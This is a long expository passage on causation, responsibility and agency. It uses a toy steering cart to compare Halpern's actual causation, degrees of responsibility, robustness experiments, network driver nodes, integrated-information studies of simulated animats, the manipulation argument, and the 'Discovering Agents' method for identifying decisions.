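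Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of cause is the right one, and tries only to show that his is useful. His definition is also hard to apply to large systems. Deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete, since there may be a huge number of sets of variables to try holding fixed.

### Degrees of responsibility

If five variables in the cart count as causes, perhaps some count for more than others. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility for causes:

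degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values we would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause in question. If something is not a cause at all, its degree is 0.

If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so k = 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others must switch before any one vote is decisive, so k = 5 and the degree is 1/6. In a 1001–0 win, the degree is 1/501. The calculation relies on the 2001 definition of cause, which permits changes to the other votes. Under the 2015 definition, no single vote causes an 11–0 win, but any six votes together do. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

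However, the degree of responsibility depends on how many variables have to change, not on how large the changes are. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls a single vote, and both vote for the winner. If the first voter is allowed to split the 1,000 votes, the second has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because an even split would make the single vote decisive and counts as a change to only one variable.

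In the cart, the sensor, chooser, relay and wheels all have degree 1, because changing any one of them alone would change the outcome. The obstacle also has degree 1, because holding the chooser's output at its actual value does not count as a change. The lamp has degree 0. The ranking therefore only separates causes from non-causes.

Redundancy would break the tie, but it would wrongly favor the relay. Suppose an engineer installs three identical choosers and has the relay pass on the majority output. With the obstacle on the left, all three output R. One of them would have to switch before either of the others became decisive, so each chooser has degree 1/2. The single relay still has degree 1, so by this measure it is more responsible for the arrival than any of the choosers. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree to check fault tolerance, since a part with a high degree has no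 adequate backup. The relay does lack a backup, but that does not make it the source of the decision.

Chockler and Halpern also define an agent's degree of blame. It is the average of the agent's degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has degree of blame 1/10.

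This is more promising, because the chooser makes predictions and the relay does not. If we treat the prediction that R leads to arrival as a belief, the chooser's degree of blame (here, credit) for the arrival is 1. We would have to invent beliefs for the relay to calculate its degree of blame. But the formula works equally well with invented beliefs, so we need to know which parts have beliefs before we can use it to distinguish the chooser from the relay. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions an agent could have taken.

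### Specificity and robustness

Philosophers of science also rank causes by specificity, the extent to which different settings of a cause lead to different states of the effect. A radio's tuning dial is a highly specific cause of what we hear, while its power switch only determines whether we hear anything. The cart's battery is like the power switch. The cart can't move without charge, but the level of charge doesn't determine which lane it takes. The chooser's output is more like the dial, since each of its two values corresponds to one lane. Specificity is therefore a reason to credit the chooser ahead of the battery, but it is equally a reason to credit the relay, whose two signals correspond to the same two lanes.

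A cause is robustly, or stably, sufficient for an effect if the effect would still follow when background conditions change. In *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020) mention a court case in which a lit match set fire to a cask of rum on a ship, the ship burned, the insurers lost heavily, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. The match led to the suicide only because many other conditions happened to be in place, which may explain why people hesitate to hold whoever lit it responsible for the death.

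To test whether people give more credit for robust causes, Grinfeld and colleagues first showed 102 people animations of a dart game. The ring that the dart hit determined whether the computer rolled one, two or three dice, and the player won if the total was at least six. One die wins in 1 of 6 results, two dice in 26 of 36, and three in 206 of 216. Participants rated winning players as more responsible when their throws had earned more dice. For a given number of dice, how close the dart landed to the centre made no significant difference. But more dice also make a win more probable, so this experiment could not separate robustness from probability.

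The next experiment compared two kinds of football player with the same success rates at free kicks. Participants watched them score either by bending the ball around a wall of defenders or by shooting straight at the wall and relying on a gap. Participants gave more credit to the players who bent the ball. The effect was clear among 22 people who watched each player's earlier kicks (p = 0.002), borderline among 20 who read the success rates instead (p = 0.095), and just significant among 46 more who also read the rates (p = 0.045). However, these players may have received more credit simply because a curved shot looks more skilful.

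An exam scenario was meant to remove that problem. A job candidate has a 30% chance of passing without preparation, and a computer picks one of two topics at random.

| Preparation | Chance of passing on a topic studied | Chance on a topic not studied | Average over both topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days on both topics | 50% | – | 50% |
| 3 days on one topic | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 5 days on both topics | 60% | – | 60% |
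| 5 days on one topic | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The computer picked cryptography. Twenty students rated, on a scale up to 100, how responsible successful candidates were for passing. Candidates who had studied both topics averaged 69.8. Those who had studied only cryptography averaged 52.8, although their preparation gave them a better chance on the topic that came up.

A final experiment with 60 students repeated this result for responsibility. But a separate group of these students, asked how far the candidate's studying had caused the exam result, showed the opposite pattern, rating the narrow preparation 76.4 and the broad preparation 63.6. Grinfeld and colleagues suggest that people judge responsibility from the candidate's viewpoint before the exam, but judge causal strength from what actually happened. The samples were small, and the researchers concede that some participants may still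 have inferred that the candidates who studied both topics were more able. Still, the results suggest that how strong a cause was and how much credit it deserves are separate questions, at least when the cause is a person pursuing a goal.

The chooser's output R leads to arrival only if the obstacle is on the left, like studying one topic, while its rule gets the cart to its destination wherever the obstacle is, like studying both. This may be why people give the chooser credit. But with a working chooser, the relay's rule of copying what it receives is just as robust to the obstacle's position. If we include faults among the background conditions, robustness favours the parts closest to the outcome, which puts the wheels first and the chooser below the relay. The chooser's R gets the cart past an obstacle on the left only if the relay and the steering both work, and the relay's R does so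 only if the steering works. Once the wheels have turned right, the cart gets past even if the relay and the steering then fail.

### Driver nodes

In network science, "driver nodes" are the variables that an outsider would have to push directly to steer a whole network into any state. This technical meaning is easy to confuse with the everyday idea of a driver. According to the review *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), controlling a network typically requires a map of its connections, the laws by which its components change, and a way to influence selected components. Structural methods try to find the driver nodes from the map alone. Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási popularized one such method in 2011. It assumes that, unless there are cycles, each node can control at most one of the nodes it points to.

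We can find the driver nodes by matching. Select as many arrows as possible, with no two selected arrows leaving the same node and no two entering the same node. Any node that no selected arrow enters is a driver node. In the chain x₁ → x₂ → x₃, we can select both arrows, so x₁ is the only driver node. To see why one is enough, suppose an outsider sets x₁ to the input u at each tick, and the other nodes follow linear rules with nonzero constants a and b:

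x₁(t + 1) = u(t), x₂(t + 1) = a·x₁(t), x₃(t + 1) = b·x₂(t).

To put the three nodes in the states p, q and r after three ticks, the outsider sends r/(ab), then q/a, then p. Each input moves one step down the chain per tick, so all three reach their intended nodes at the same time. If x₁ instead pointed directly to both x₂ and x₃, they would always receive the same signal, and their values would stay in the fixed ratio a : b. The outsider would need to push one of them separately, as well as x₁, so the fork has two driver nodes.

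The cart's diagram contains such a fork, because the chooser's output goes to both the relay and the lamp. A matching can include at most five of the diagram's seven arrows, and there are two ways to select five. The obstacle is a driver node in both, along with the lamp in one and the relay in the other. The chooser is never a driver node, because both matchings include the arrow from the sensor to the chooser. The lamp can be a driver node even though it affects nothing, because setting every variable in the cart requires setting the lamp independently of the relay.

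In *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, Gates and Rocha (2015) argue that these methods mislead even about control, because the arrows leave out the rules. They examined networks of on/off variables, including a three-node pattern with arrows from x₁ to x₂, from x₂ to x₃ and from x₁ to x₃. The matching rule makes x₁ the only driver node. There are 64 ways to assign rules to this pattern, but an outsider can move the network from any state to any other by flipping x₁ in only 8 of them. Some of the rules ignore their inputs, but even in the 20 networks where every arrow has an effect, x₁ gives full control in only 4.

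Larger models gave similar results. For a 12-variable model of the cell cycle in yeast, the matching rule identified cell size as the only driver node. In the model, flipping that variable made only about 2% of the other states reachable on average. The errors also ran in the opposite direction. In a 17-variable model of gene activity in fruit-fly embryos, three variables are enough to move a cell between all its stable patterns, while the matching rule required four. (The rule aims at control of every state, but its four variables did not come close to achieving that either.)

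Even with the rules included, a variable that is good for steering a system may not be where a decision is made. The three variables in the fly model are a protein that acts upstream of the rest and two signals from neighbouring cells. The internal variables had negligible influence when Gates and Rocha controlled them one at a time. Anyone who can forge the sensor's reading can send the cart down whichever lane they like, because the chooser, further along, dependably selects the lane from that reading. Likewise, it is easy to steer people through a newspaper they always believe, but the newspaper does not make their decisions.

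### Why the relay keeps its place

These tests are still good at ruling out parts and features that make no difference. Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, describe a delivery robot that has only carried blue crates. A program that learns from the robot's records might conclude that it can deliver only blue crates, but experiments with other crates would show that colour is irrelevant. They run sequences of a robot's actions in a simulator and infer from the results when each action is possible and what it does. They mark the robot's actions as decisions in the model from the start, so the experiments show what the decisions lead to, but not which variables are decisions.

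Actual causation has a related weakness. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that it permits the same infeasible interventions as ordinary causal models. The relay passes the test for actual causation even though a working relay could not have sent L after receiving R, so passing the test does not show that a part had an option.

Tracing the causes further back does not show which part drives the outcome either, because the sensor and the obstacle cause the chooser's output. The tests leave out why each part follows its rule. At most, they use the rule as a list of which output goes with which input, and on such a list the chooser looks like a relay that inverts its signal. To tell the two apart, we could change what the outputs lead to, for example by swapping the wires to the wheels, and see whether either part adopts a different rule.

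## Does an action originate in the machine, its inputs or its builders?

When the obstacle is on the left, the chooser outputs R because its sensor reads L and its rule gives R for that reading. The reading came from the road, and a programmer wrote the rule. The causes of a machine's action, traced back far enough, lie outside the machine, so an action cannot originate there in the sense of having no outside causes. We can still ask how much the machine's own parts contributed, and whether something outside explains the action better than anything inside does. Neuroscientists have tried to measure the internal contribution in simulated creatures. Philosophers have argued mostly about outside explanations, using designers as their test case.

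### Calculating what caused what

The measurement uses an account of actual causation from *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017), developed for networks whose elements all update at each tick of a clock. The account covers every state the network could have been in one tick earlier and gives each cause a strength in bits, whereas Halpern's definition requires one change that would have prevented the outcome.

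Their example has two elements, OR and AND, and each takes input from both. OR turns on if at least one was on at the previous tick, and AND turns on only if both were.

| Previous state | OR next | AND next |
|---|---|---|
| both off | off | off |
| only AND on | on | off |
| only OR on | on | off |
| both on | on | on |

Suppose that only OR is on at one tick and again at the next. To find what caused OR to be on, we treat the four previous states as equally likely, as if someone had set them at random. The chance that OR was on beforehand is then 1/2. Three of the four states lead to OR being on, and OR was on in two of those three, so learning the result raises the chance to 2/3. The strength of the cause is

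log₂( (2/3) / (1/2) ) = 0.415 bits.

The same result lowers the probability that AND was off from 1/2 to 1/3, so AND being off did not cause it. It raises the probability of the complete previous state, OR on and AND off, from 1/4 to 1/3, which also gives 0.415 bits. Under this account, the smaller of two equally strong candidates is the cause, so the cause is that OR was on. By the same calculation, AND is off now because it was off before.

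The combined result, OR on and AND off, has a cause of its own. If we infer each element's previous state from its own current state alone, the chance that both inferences are right is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The two current states together leave only two possible previous states, so the chance of the actual one is 1/2. The combination therefore adds log₂( (1/2) / (4/9) ) = 0.17 bits.

Albantakis and colleagues derive the procedure from five requirements. The network's rules must permit the transition (realization). Both single elements and groups of elements can be causes and effects (composition). An effect must make its cause more probable (information), and a group must raise that probability more than its members do separately (integration). Each effect has at most one cause, the strongest candidate (exclusion). The procedure covers only direct causes, one time step back.

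### Agents that catch falling blocks

In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) applied this account to simulated agents called animats. An animat moves left or right along the bottom of a grid while a block falls diagonally towards it. It has to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Its network, called a Markov Brain, has up to eight on/off elements: two sensors, two motors, and four hidden elements between them. A sensor turns on when a block is directly above it at any height. The motors send nothing back to the rest of the network.

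The researchers evolved the networks instead of designing them. For each of three conditions, they started 50 populations of 100 animats with random genomes and ran them for 30,000 generations, with more successful animats leaving more mutated copies.

| Condition | Sensors | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Animats with at least 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 | 49 of 50 |
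| Hard task | 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 of 50 |

The sensors are one unit apart, so a block that covers both at once must be size 3 rather than size 1. An animat with a single sensor has to combine readings from several ticks instead. In the hard task, blocks of size 3 and size 4 can both cover the two sensors, so the animat again needs memory to tell them apart. Even the baseline animats need some memory to tell which way a block is moving.

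In one trial, an animat moved right at tick 15, meaning its first motor was off and its second was on. The state of one sensor and one hidden element caused the first motor to be off, with a strength of 1.415 bits. The state of the same sensor and two other hidden elements caused the second motor to be on, with a strength of 0.415 bits. The combined state of the motors had the same cause as the second motor's state, adding another 0.415 bits. To get the internal share, Juel and colleagues divide the strength of each cause equally among its elements. The hidden elements get half of the 1.415 bits and two thirds of each 0.415, which comes to 1.26 of the 2.245 bits, or about 56%. The equal division is a convention, since the researchers did not calculate separate strengths for the sensor and the hidden elements.

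The animat's other sensor was wired to both motors but was not part of any cause at tick 15. It did contribute when the animat moved right again at tick 32. So the same action by the same animat can have different causes at different times, which a wiring diagram alone would not show.

To trace causes of causes, the researchers took all the elements in the direct causes, found the causes of their states one tick earlier, and repeated the step. They stopped when only sensors remained, or after 15 ticks.

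When only direct causes were counted, the one-sensor animats had a higher internal share than the baseline animats. In the hard task, the direct causes included more elements, but the internal share was similar to the baseline. The longer causal chains differed from the baseline in both demanding conditions. They lasted longer and took more varied forms, and both sensors and hidden elements contributed more strength to them. Juel and colleagues had expected harder conditions to increase the contribution of internal elements. The total internal contribution along the chains did increase in both conditions, but the internal share of the chain rose only when the animats had to make up for a missing sensor.

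The main results for one sensor come from the 11 successful animats, while those for the other conditions include all 50. Restricting the one-sensor group to its best members changed every measure of the chains, so some of the difference between conditions may reflect success at the task rather than the loss of a sensor.

The internal share also gives a strange result for the cart. Suppose each signal takes one tick, and treat the chooser and relay as hidden elements and the wheels as the motor. The wheels turn right because the relay sent R, the relay sent R because the chooser output R, and the chooser output R because the sensor read L. Each cause has a strength of 1 bit, and two of the three lie inside, so the internal share is 2/3. With eight relays in a row it would be 9/10, and replacing the chooser with a lookup table would not change either figure. Adding a memory that only holds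 the sensor's reading for a few ticks would also raise the share, although the road would still determine the lane as completely as before.

So the measure is better at showing how long a signal stays inside a machine than where a decision comes from. Juel and colleagues leave open whether a cause of a cause is itself a cause. They also take the boundary of each animat as given, and the internal share depends on that boundary.

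### An agent at a coarse level

In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) try to derive the boundary from the causal structure. They studied one animat that correctly caught or avoided blocks in 97.7% of trials. At a coarse level, it had two sensors, two motors and three hidden elements, A, B and C. At a fine level, each hidden element and each motor consisted of 10 to 17 simple logic gates, for a total of 72 elements including the sensors. Each coarse update spanned four gate updates, and the coarse description included only the state of each group's output gate after the fourth update.

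The measure they used, Φ (phi) or integrated information, comes from a theory of consciousness. Researchers calculate Φ by cutting the connections from one part of a system to the rest, where this makes the least difference, and measuring how much the cut changes the constraints that the elements place on one another. Φ is zero if signals run only one way between two parts. In the state they examined, A, B and C together had Φ = 0.213, and the 43 gates that made them up had Φ = 0.032. In this theory, a peak in Φ marks the boundary of a causal unit, so the researchers concluded that the coarse system was more autonomous than its gates. The sensors and motors lay outside the boundary, so on this view they belong to the animat's environment.

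The coarse level also had a cause that the fine level lacked. When the animat moved left, one motor's output gate was on because both its inputs were on, and the other's was off because one of its inputs was off. The gates shared no inputs, so nothing one tick earlier explained why the two states occurred together. At the coarse level, the combined motor state had its own cause, a particular state of A, C and one sensor, with a strength of 0.35 bits.

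This may weaken the case for fine-level explanation less than it seems. One coarse tick lasts four fine ticks, which is long enough for signals from a common source to reach both motors, so a fine-level analysis that looked four ticks back might also find a joint cause. When the researchers traced the gates' causes back in time, causal strength did peak every four ticks at the output gates of the groups, where many signals meet. But they had built the gates into those groups themselves, and the system was too large for them to check every other grouping.

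All the signals in the cart's diagram run one way, so any set of its parts has Φ = 0 and the cart has no inside in this sense. This shows that a system can compare lanes deliberately without having a high Φ. A chooser with loops in its circuitry might have a boundary of its own. Proponents of the theory go further and deny that computers choose at all.

### The manipulation argument

None of these measurements includes the builder, even when the builder arranged for the action to happen. The manipulation argument starts from such a case. In *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard‑Line Reply*, Moore (2024) calls it the most powerful contemporary objection to compatibilism.

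Two philosophers, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, adapted it from a thought experiment by Alfred Mele. Danny finds a wallet containing $500 and the owner's ID, considers returning it, and decides to keep the money. His universe is deterministic, so events before his birth made this decision certain. Manny lives exactly the same life, but a goddess called Diana put together the zygote he grew from. She wanted the theft to happen, and worked out from the state of the universe and its laws which arrangement of atoms would lead to it thirty years later. The argument then runs:

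1. Manny does not steal freely and is not responsible for the theft.
2. Diana's planning does not differ from ordinary determinism in any way that matters to freedom or responsibility.
3. So Danny does not steal freely either, and neither does anyone else in a deterministic universe.

If we replace Diana with a programmer and the theft with a right turn, the turn seems to be the programmer's action, not the cart's.

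"Hard-line" compatibilists reject premise 1 and accept that Manny is free, while "soft-line" compatibilists reject premise 2 and look for a difference between the cases. In *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, Tierney and Glick report the philosopher Michael McKenna's worry about the soft line. An opponent can probably rewrite the story so that Manny meets whatever condition the compatibilist says he fails to meet.

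*Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism* (2022) argues that determinism and Diana's manipulation affect our practices of holding people responsible in different ways, because determinism applies to everything in a universe while Diana manipulates one person in it. John Martin Fischer instead distinguishes between kinds of manipulation. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he holds that a plan confined to the start of someone's life leaves that person responsible, but direct and immediate interference does not. By this distinction, a programmer who writes the chooser's rule and never intervenes again would differ from an operator who overrides the chooser by radio.

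### A causal definition of the source

In 2017, Deery and Nahmias proposed a general definition in terms of interventions, which Tierney and Glick quote and criticise. The causal source of an event is the variable with the strongest "causal invariance" relation to it. To find it, we compare each cause X of an event Y with the other causes on two points, for which Tierney and Glick supply the names:

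- Reliability: with background conditions fixed, over how wide a range of settings of X does the relation correctly predict Y?
- Stability: over how wide a range of changes to the background conditions does the relation continue to predict Y?

A variable is the source of an action if no other cause ranks higher, so several variables can tie. Deery and Nahmias add that someone is free and responsible only if the source of their action is the part of their psychology that compatibilists typically consider sufficient for free will.

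Danny's decision passes the test because he would have kept the money whatever the weather or the color of the wallet. His upbringing and conception are much weaker candidates for the source of the theft. His parents' hope for a child, for example, would have led to a theft only if thirty years of other events had gone exactly as they did.

Diana's decision is a more stable cause of the theft than Manny's. Torek's *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism* recounts an example from Deery and Nahmias in which the thief's sister phones with exciting news just before he reaches the wallet. An ordinary thief would take the call and walk past. Diana would have foreseen the call and arranged for her thief's phone to be switched off. Her decision therefore leads to the theft even in conditions where the thief's own deliberation would not, so she is the source of the theft.

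This verdict depends on what the variable for Diana stands for. She acts only once, thirty years in advance, and the philosopher Marius Usher objects that she could do nothing if it rained on the day of the theft. Tierney and Glick reply that in a world where it was always going to rain, she would have made a different zygote. The stable cause is then her decision that the theft should happen, together with her readiness to adapt the means. The particular arrangement of atoms in the zygote is as fragile a cause as Danny's conception. If a machine that formed by chance had produced the same zygote, Deery and Nahmias would say that Manny could be free and responsible, although nothing in his life or his head would be different.

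Diana also needs extraordinary foresight. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, argue that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours. Torek points out that tiny differences can grow into large ones, so to guarantee the theft Diana must know the microscopic state of everything within 30 light-years. He adds that at this level the known fundamental laws work equally well in both directions of time. If Bernie, his name for the ordinary thief, were different, the past would have to be different too, so the past, unlike Diana's plan, is not fixed independently of what Bernie does.

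Neither point does much to defend the cart. Todd asks why Diana isn't nervous that the man she designed might act differently, and takes her confidence as a sign that he is not free to. Anyone who knows the cart's rules and the obstacle's position, including the programmer, can predict its turn just as confidently.

### When reliability and stability disagree

Tierney and Glick object that the more reliable of two causes can be the less stable one. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim on a Thursday. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause because it could have taken many forms, such as a different method or day, and each would predict how the murder went, whereas the boss decided only whether to hire someone and whom to hire. But the boss's order is the more stable cause because it gives the assassin a reason to carry on in bad weather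 or with a cold, and the boss can hire someone else if the attempt fails.

If the source has to rank highest on both measures, the murder has no source and nobody is responsible for it, which is hard to believe. If ranking highest or tying on either one is enough, the boss and the assassin are both sources, but so is Manny, who ties with Diana on reliability, and the test no longer distinguishes Manny from Danny. If reliability takes priority, the assassin alone is responsible, because there were more ways to carry out the murder than to order it.

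Giving priority to stability works no better. Suppose a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. If the pothole would lead to a crash under a wider range of conditions than the distraction would, the pothole would be the source and the driver would be excused. Treating sourcehood as a matter of degree avoids these results, but it would make Manny and Danny equally responsible, because their decisions are equally stable and reliable causes.

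These objections weaken the claim about responsibility more than the idea of comparing causes. Several people can each be fully morally responsible for the same action, and their responsibility depends on whether they did wrong, which we cannot infer from stability. A narrower question, such as whether the programmer or the chooser better explains what the cart did, can have a useful answer even if nobody deserves blame.

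### The cart and its programmer

Suppose the obstacle is on the left, and an ordinary programmer gave the cart its usual rule without knowing where obstacles would be. The obstacle's position is then the most important background condition.

| Cause | Does it still predict the lane if the obstacle moves? | Does it still predict arrival? |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer's choice of rule | no | yes |
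| The chooser's output | yes | no |
| The relay's signal | yes | no |

The programmer is the best candidate for the source of the cart's arrival, because the rule is more robust than any single output. For the right turn, the chooser is the better candidate on stability, because R sends the cart right wherever the obstacle is and the programmer's rule does not. But the programmer could have installed any of four policies, each of which lets us predict the lane once we know where the obstacle is, while the chooser has only two outputs. If we count these policies and outputs as the ranges of settings, the programmer is the better candidate on reliability, and the cart has the same problem as the boss and the assassin.

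The relay raises a further difficulty. Its signal is at least as stable a cause of the turn as the chooser's output, and more stable if a faulty relay counts as a change in background conditions. *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* describes these conditions roughly as any factors not causally between the cause and its effect, which leaves it unclear whether such a fault counts. People differ from the cart because they can often reach a goal in another way. If Danny's right hand were full, he could pick up the wallet with his left, so his decision is a more stable cause of the theft than any one nerve signal. The chooser would have the same advantage over the relay if it could detect a failure and send its output down a second line.

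A builder's plans matter to a machine in a way that parents' plans rarely matter to a child. The programmer wanted the cart to arrive and would have written a different rule if this one had failed in testing. Kenton and colleagues test for agents by looking for this kind of adaptation, and they count a thermostat's designers as part of the agent for a similar reason.

To calculate the internal share of an action, we need the complete rule for every element, including its response to states that never occur, as well as a record of the run and a boundary between sensors and hidden elements. The number of subsets to search grows quickly with the number of elements. The 43 gates in the 2020 study have about 8.8 trillion subsets, and Albantakis and colleagues had to use shortcuts that relied on the gates' modular layout. We can apply Deery and Nahmias's definition without analysing the gates,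 but we need to know what the builder wanted and foresaw, what the builder would have done under other conditions, and which changes of condition count. Bourrat's *Measuring causal invariance formally* proposes two numerical measures of invariance, but someone still has to supply the information about the builder.

The methods can disagree about a single run because they use different information. Suppose a programmer wants the cart to go right today, knows where the obstacle will be, and would change the rule or repair the relay if anything threatened the plan. The obstacle is on the left, so the programmer leaves the usual chooser in place. All the cart's signals are the same as on an ordinary day and the internal share is still 2/3, but the programmer is now the source of the turn by Deery and Nahmias's definition.

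## How can an experiment tell a decision from an ordinary event?

Suppose someone swaps the wires to the cart's wheels, so that the signal L turns them right and R turns them left. A chooser that knows about the swap should change its rule, because its old outputs would now send the cart into the obstacle. The relay will keep copying. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

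The definition develops Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent's outputs. A firm sets the price it expects to be most profitable, and would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Both the price and the rock's size may be optimal as things stand, so we have to change the situation to tell which is a decision.

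### Rules as variables

An ordinary causal diagram cannot show such a change, because its variables stand for values and its rules stay fixed. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a mechanism variable for each ordinary, or "object-level", variable. The mechanism variable stands for the rule that sets the object-level variable's value. In the cart, W is the lane the wheels take, and its mechanism variable W̃ is the rule that relates this lane to the relay's signal. Swapping the wires changes W̃ from "the same lane as the signal" to "the other lane".

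Arrows can connect mechanism variables too. An arrow from W̃ to C̃ means that a change in the steering changes the chooser's policy. Much work on causality assumes no such arrows exist. For instance, the physical law that relates air temperature to altitude is the same in every country, however high. Kenton and colleagues look for exceptions to this independence, because a decision rule is a mechanism that depends on other mechanisms.

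An experimenter can intervene in two ways. An object-level intervention sets a value after all the rules are in place, as when the technician fed L into the chooser's output line, so the chooser's policy cannot respond to it. A mechanism intervention changes a rule early enough for an agent to learn of the change and pick its policy accordingly. For example, if an animal learns only from earlier trials, changing one trial after it has finished learning is an object-level intervention, while changing every trial is a mechanism intervention. To find the animal's policy, we watch what it does over many trials once its behaviour has settled.

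### A mouse on ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. D is its choice, X is the square it reaches, and U is 1 if it gets some cheese and 0 otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the opposite one otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse can find the cheese on the right without slipping, or slip away from the right and find it on the left, so

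P(U = 1 | do(D = right)) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

P(U = 1 | do(D = left)) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30

The best policy is to go right. Changing p or q can reverse this:

| p (no slip) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese going right | Chance going left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
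| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

In the last row, the cheese is usually on the left, but the mouse usually slips, so it does best by aiming away from the cheese. If either probability is 0.5, both directions give an even chance of reaching the cheese.

A mouse that learns how slippery the ice is and where the cheese is placed will adapt to both, so arrows run from X̃ (the slipperiness) and Ũ (the placing of the cheese) to D̃ (the mouse's policy). But the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. We can show this by making the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by handing it out at random. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, and the arrow from X̃ disappears. The arrow from Ũ remains, because U (getting the cheese) has no further effects to remove.

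Kenton and colleagues call the arrow from Ũ terminal. An arrow from the mechanism of one variable, G, to the mechanism of another, D, is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- D's rule still responds to changes in G's rule when the variables directly after G stop responding to G.
- D's rule no longer responds to those changes when the variables directly after D stop responding to D.

The first condition identifies what an agent values for its own sake. The second tests whether the agent adapts because of its actions' effects, since a mouse whose movements had no effects would have no reason to change them.

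### From experiments to a diagram

The paper's first algorithm takes two variables at a time, holds all the others fixed by intervention, varies the first, and draws an arrow from it to the second if the second ever changes. It does this for both object-level and mechanism variables. Then, for each arrow between mechanisms, it removes the downstream effects as described above and marks the arrow as terminal if it passes both checks.

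The second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to label the object-level variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility, meaning something an agent values, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. The rest are chance variables. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the mouse, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable.

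The result is a causal influence diagram, a causal diagram that also marks decisions and utilities. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) draw decisions as squares, utilities as diamonds and everything else as circles. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The model has no rule for a decision node, because the agent's policy supplies it. Researchers had already used these diagrams to study what an AI system has an incentive to do, but they usually assumed which nodes were decisions. The two algorithms use experiments to identify them.

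The method could require many experiments. The cart's seven variables and their seven mechanisms give 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs to test. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables, and zac_kenton (2022), in a comment on *Discovering Agents*, a forum post that summarises the paper, estimates that the running time does too. In the worst case, though, the algorithm has to test each pair under every combination of settings of the other variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially.

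### What the guarantee requires

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions.

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| 1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from those of other agents, with at least one of each | The algorithms merge two agents into one, or miss an agent |
| 2. Every agent picks a best policy in every situation, given what the other agents do | An agent that is uninformed or incompetent does not adapt, so it looks like an ordinary mechanism |
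| 3. Agents break ties between equally good policies in a fixed order | A switch made for no reason looks like a response |
| 4. Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter | Something that is not an agent receives the label "decision" |
| 5. Experimenters can replace any variable's rule with any deterministic rule | The experimenters may be unable to make the one change that would reveal an arrow |

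The paper gives two examples that break the first assumption. In one, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can learn only by watching the human. Both have the same utility, and the second algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. In the other, an agent's decision has no effect on its own utility, which depends on what a second agent does. The algorithm labels the first agent's decision a chance event, although that agent could still benefit from its policy if the policy changes how the second agent behaves.

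If the cart had a switch for changing the destination, a cable from this switch could make the relay invert its signal. The relay's rule would then change when what counts as arrival changes. But it would change in the same way when the wheels did not respond to the relay, so the arrow would fail the second condition and the relay would not be a decision. The fourth assumption rules out a cable that works only while the wheels respond to the relay, because such a cable would produce a terminal arrow and the algorithm would wrongly label the relay a decision.

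No person or animal always picks the best policy, so the second assumption is never strictly true of them. But finding a decision requires weaker conditions than proving the whole diagram correct. The model must include the utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and the agent must care about that variable enough for it to shape the policy. The experimenters must also be able to change the best policy in a way the agent can respond to. The algorithm finds every decision that meets these conditions, but it may also label some ordinary events as decisions.

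### The cart with its steering reversed

Suppose the cart's chooser stores a description of the steering and uses it to predict where each output will lead. To run the test, a technician swaps the wires and updates the description. With the obstacle on the left, the chooser now predicts that R will turn the wheels left and fail, and that L will turn them right and succeed.

| Part | Rule with normal steering | Rule with reversed steering |
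|---|---|---|
| Chooser, informed | output the lane the sensor does not indicate | output the lane the sensor indicates |
| Lookup table | output the lane the sensor does not indicate | the same |
| Relay | copy the signal | the same |

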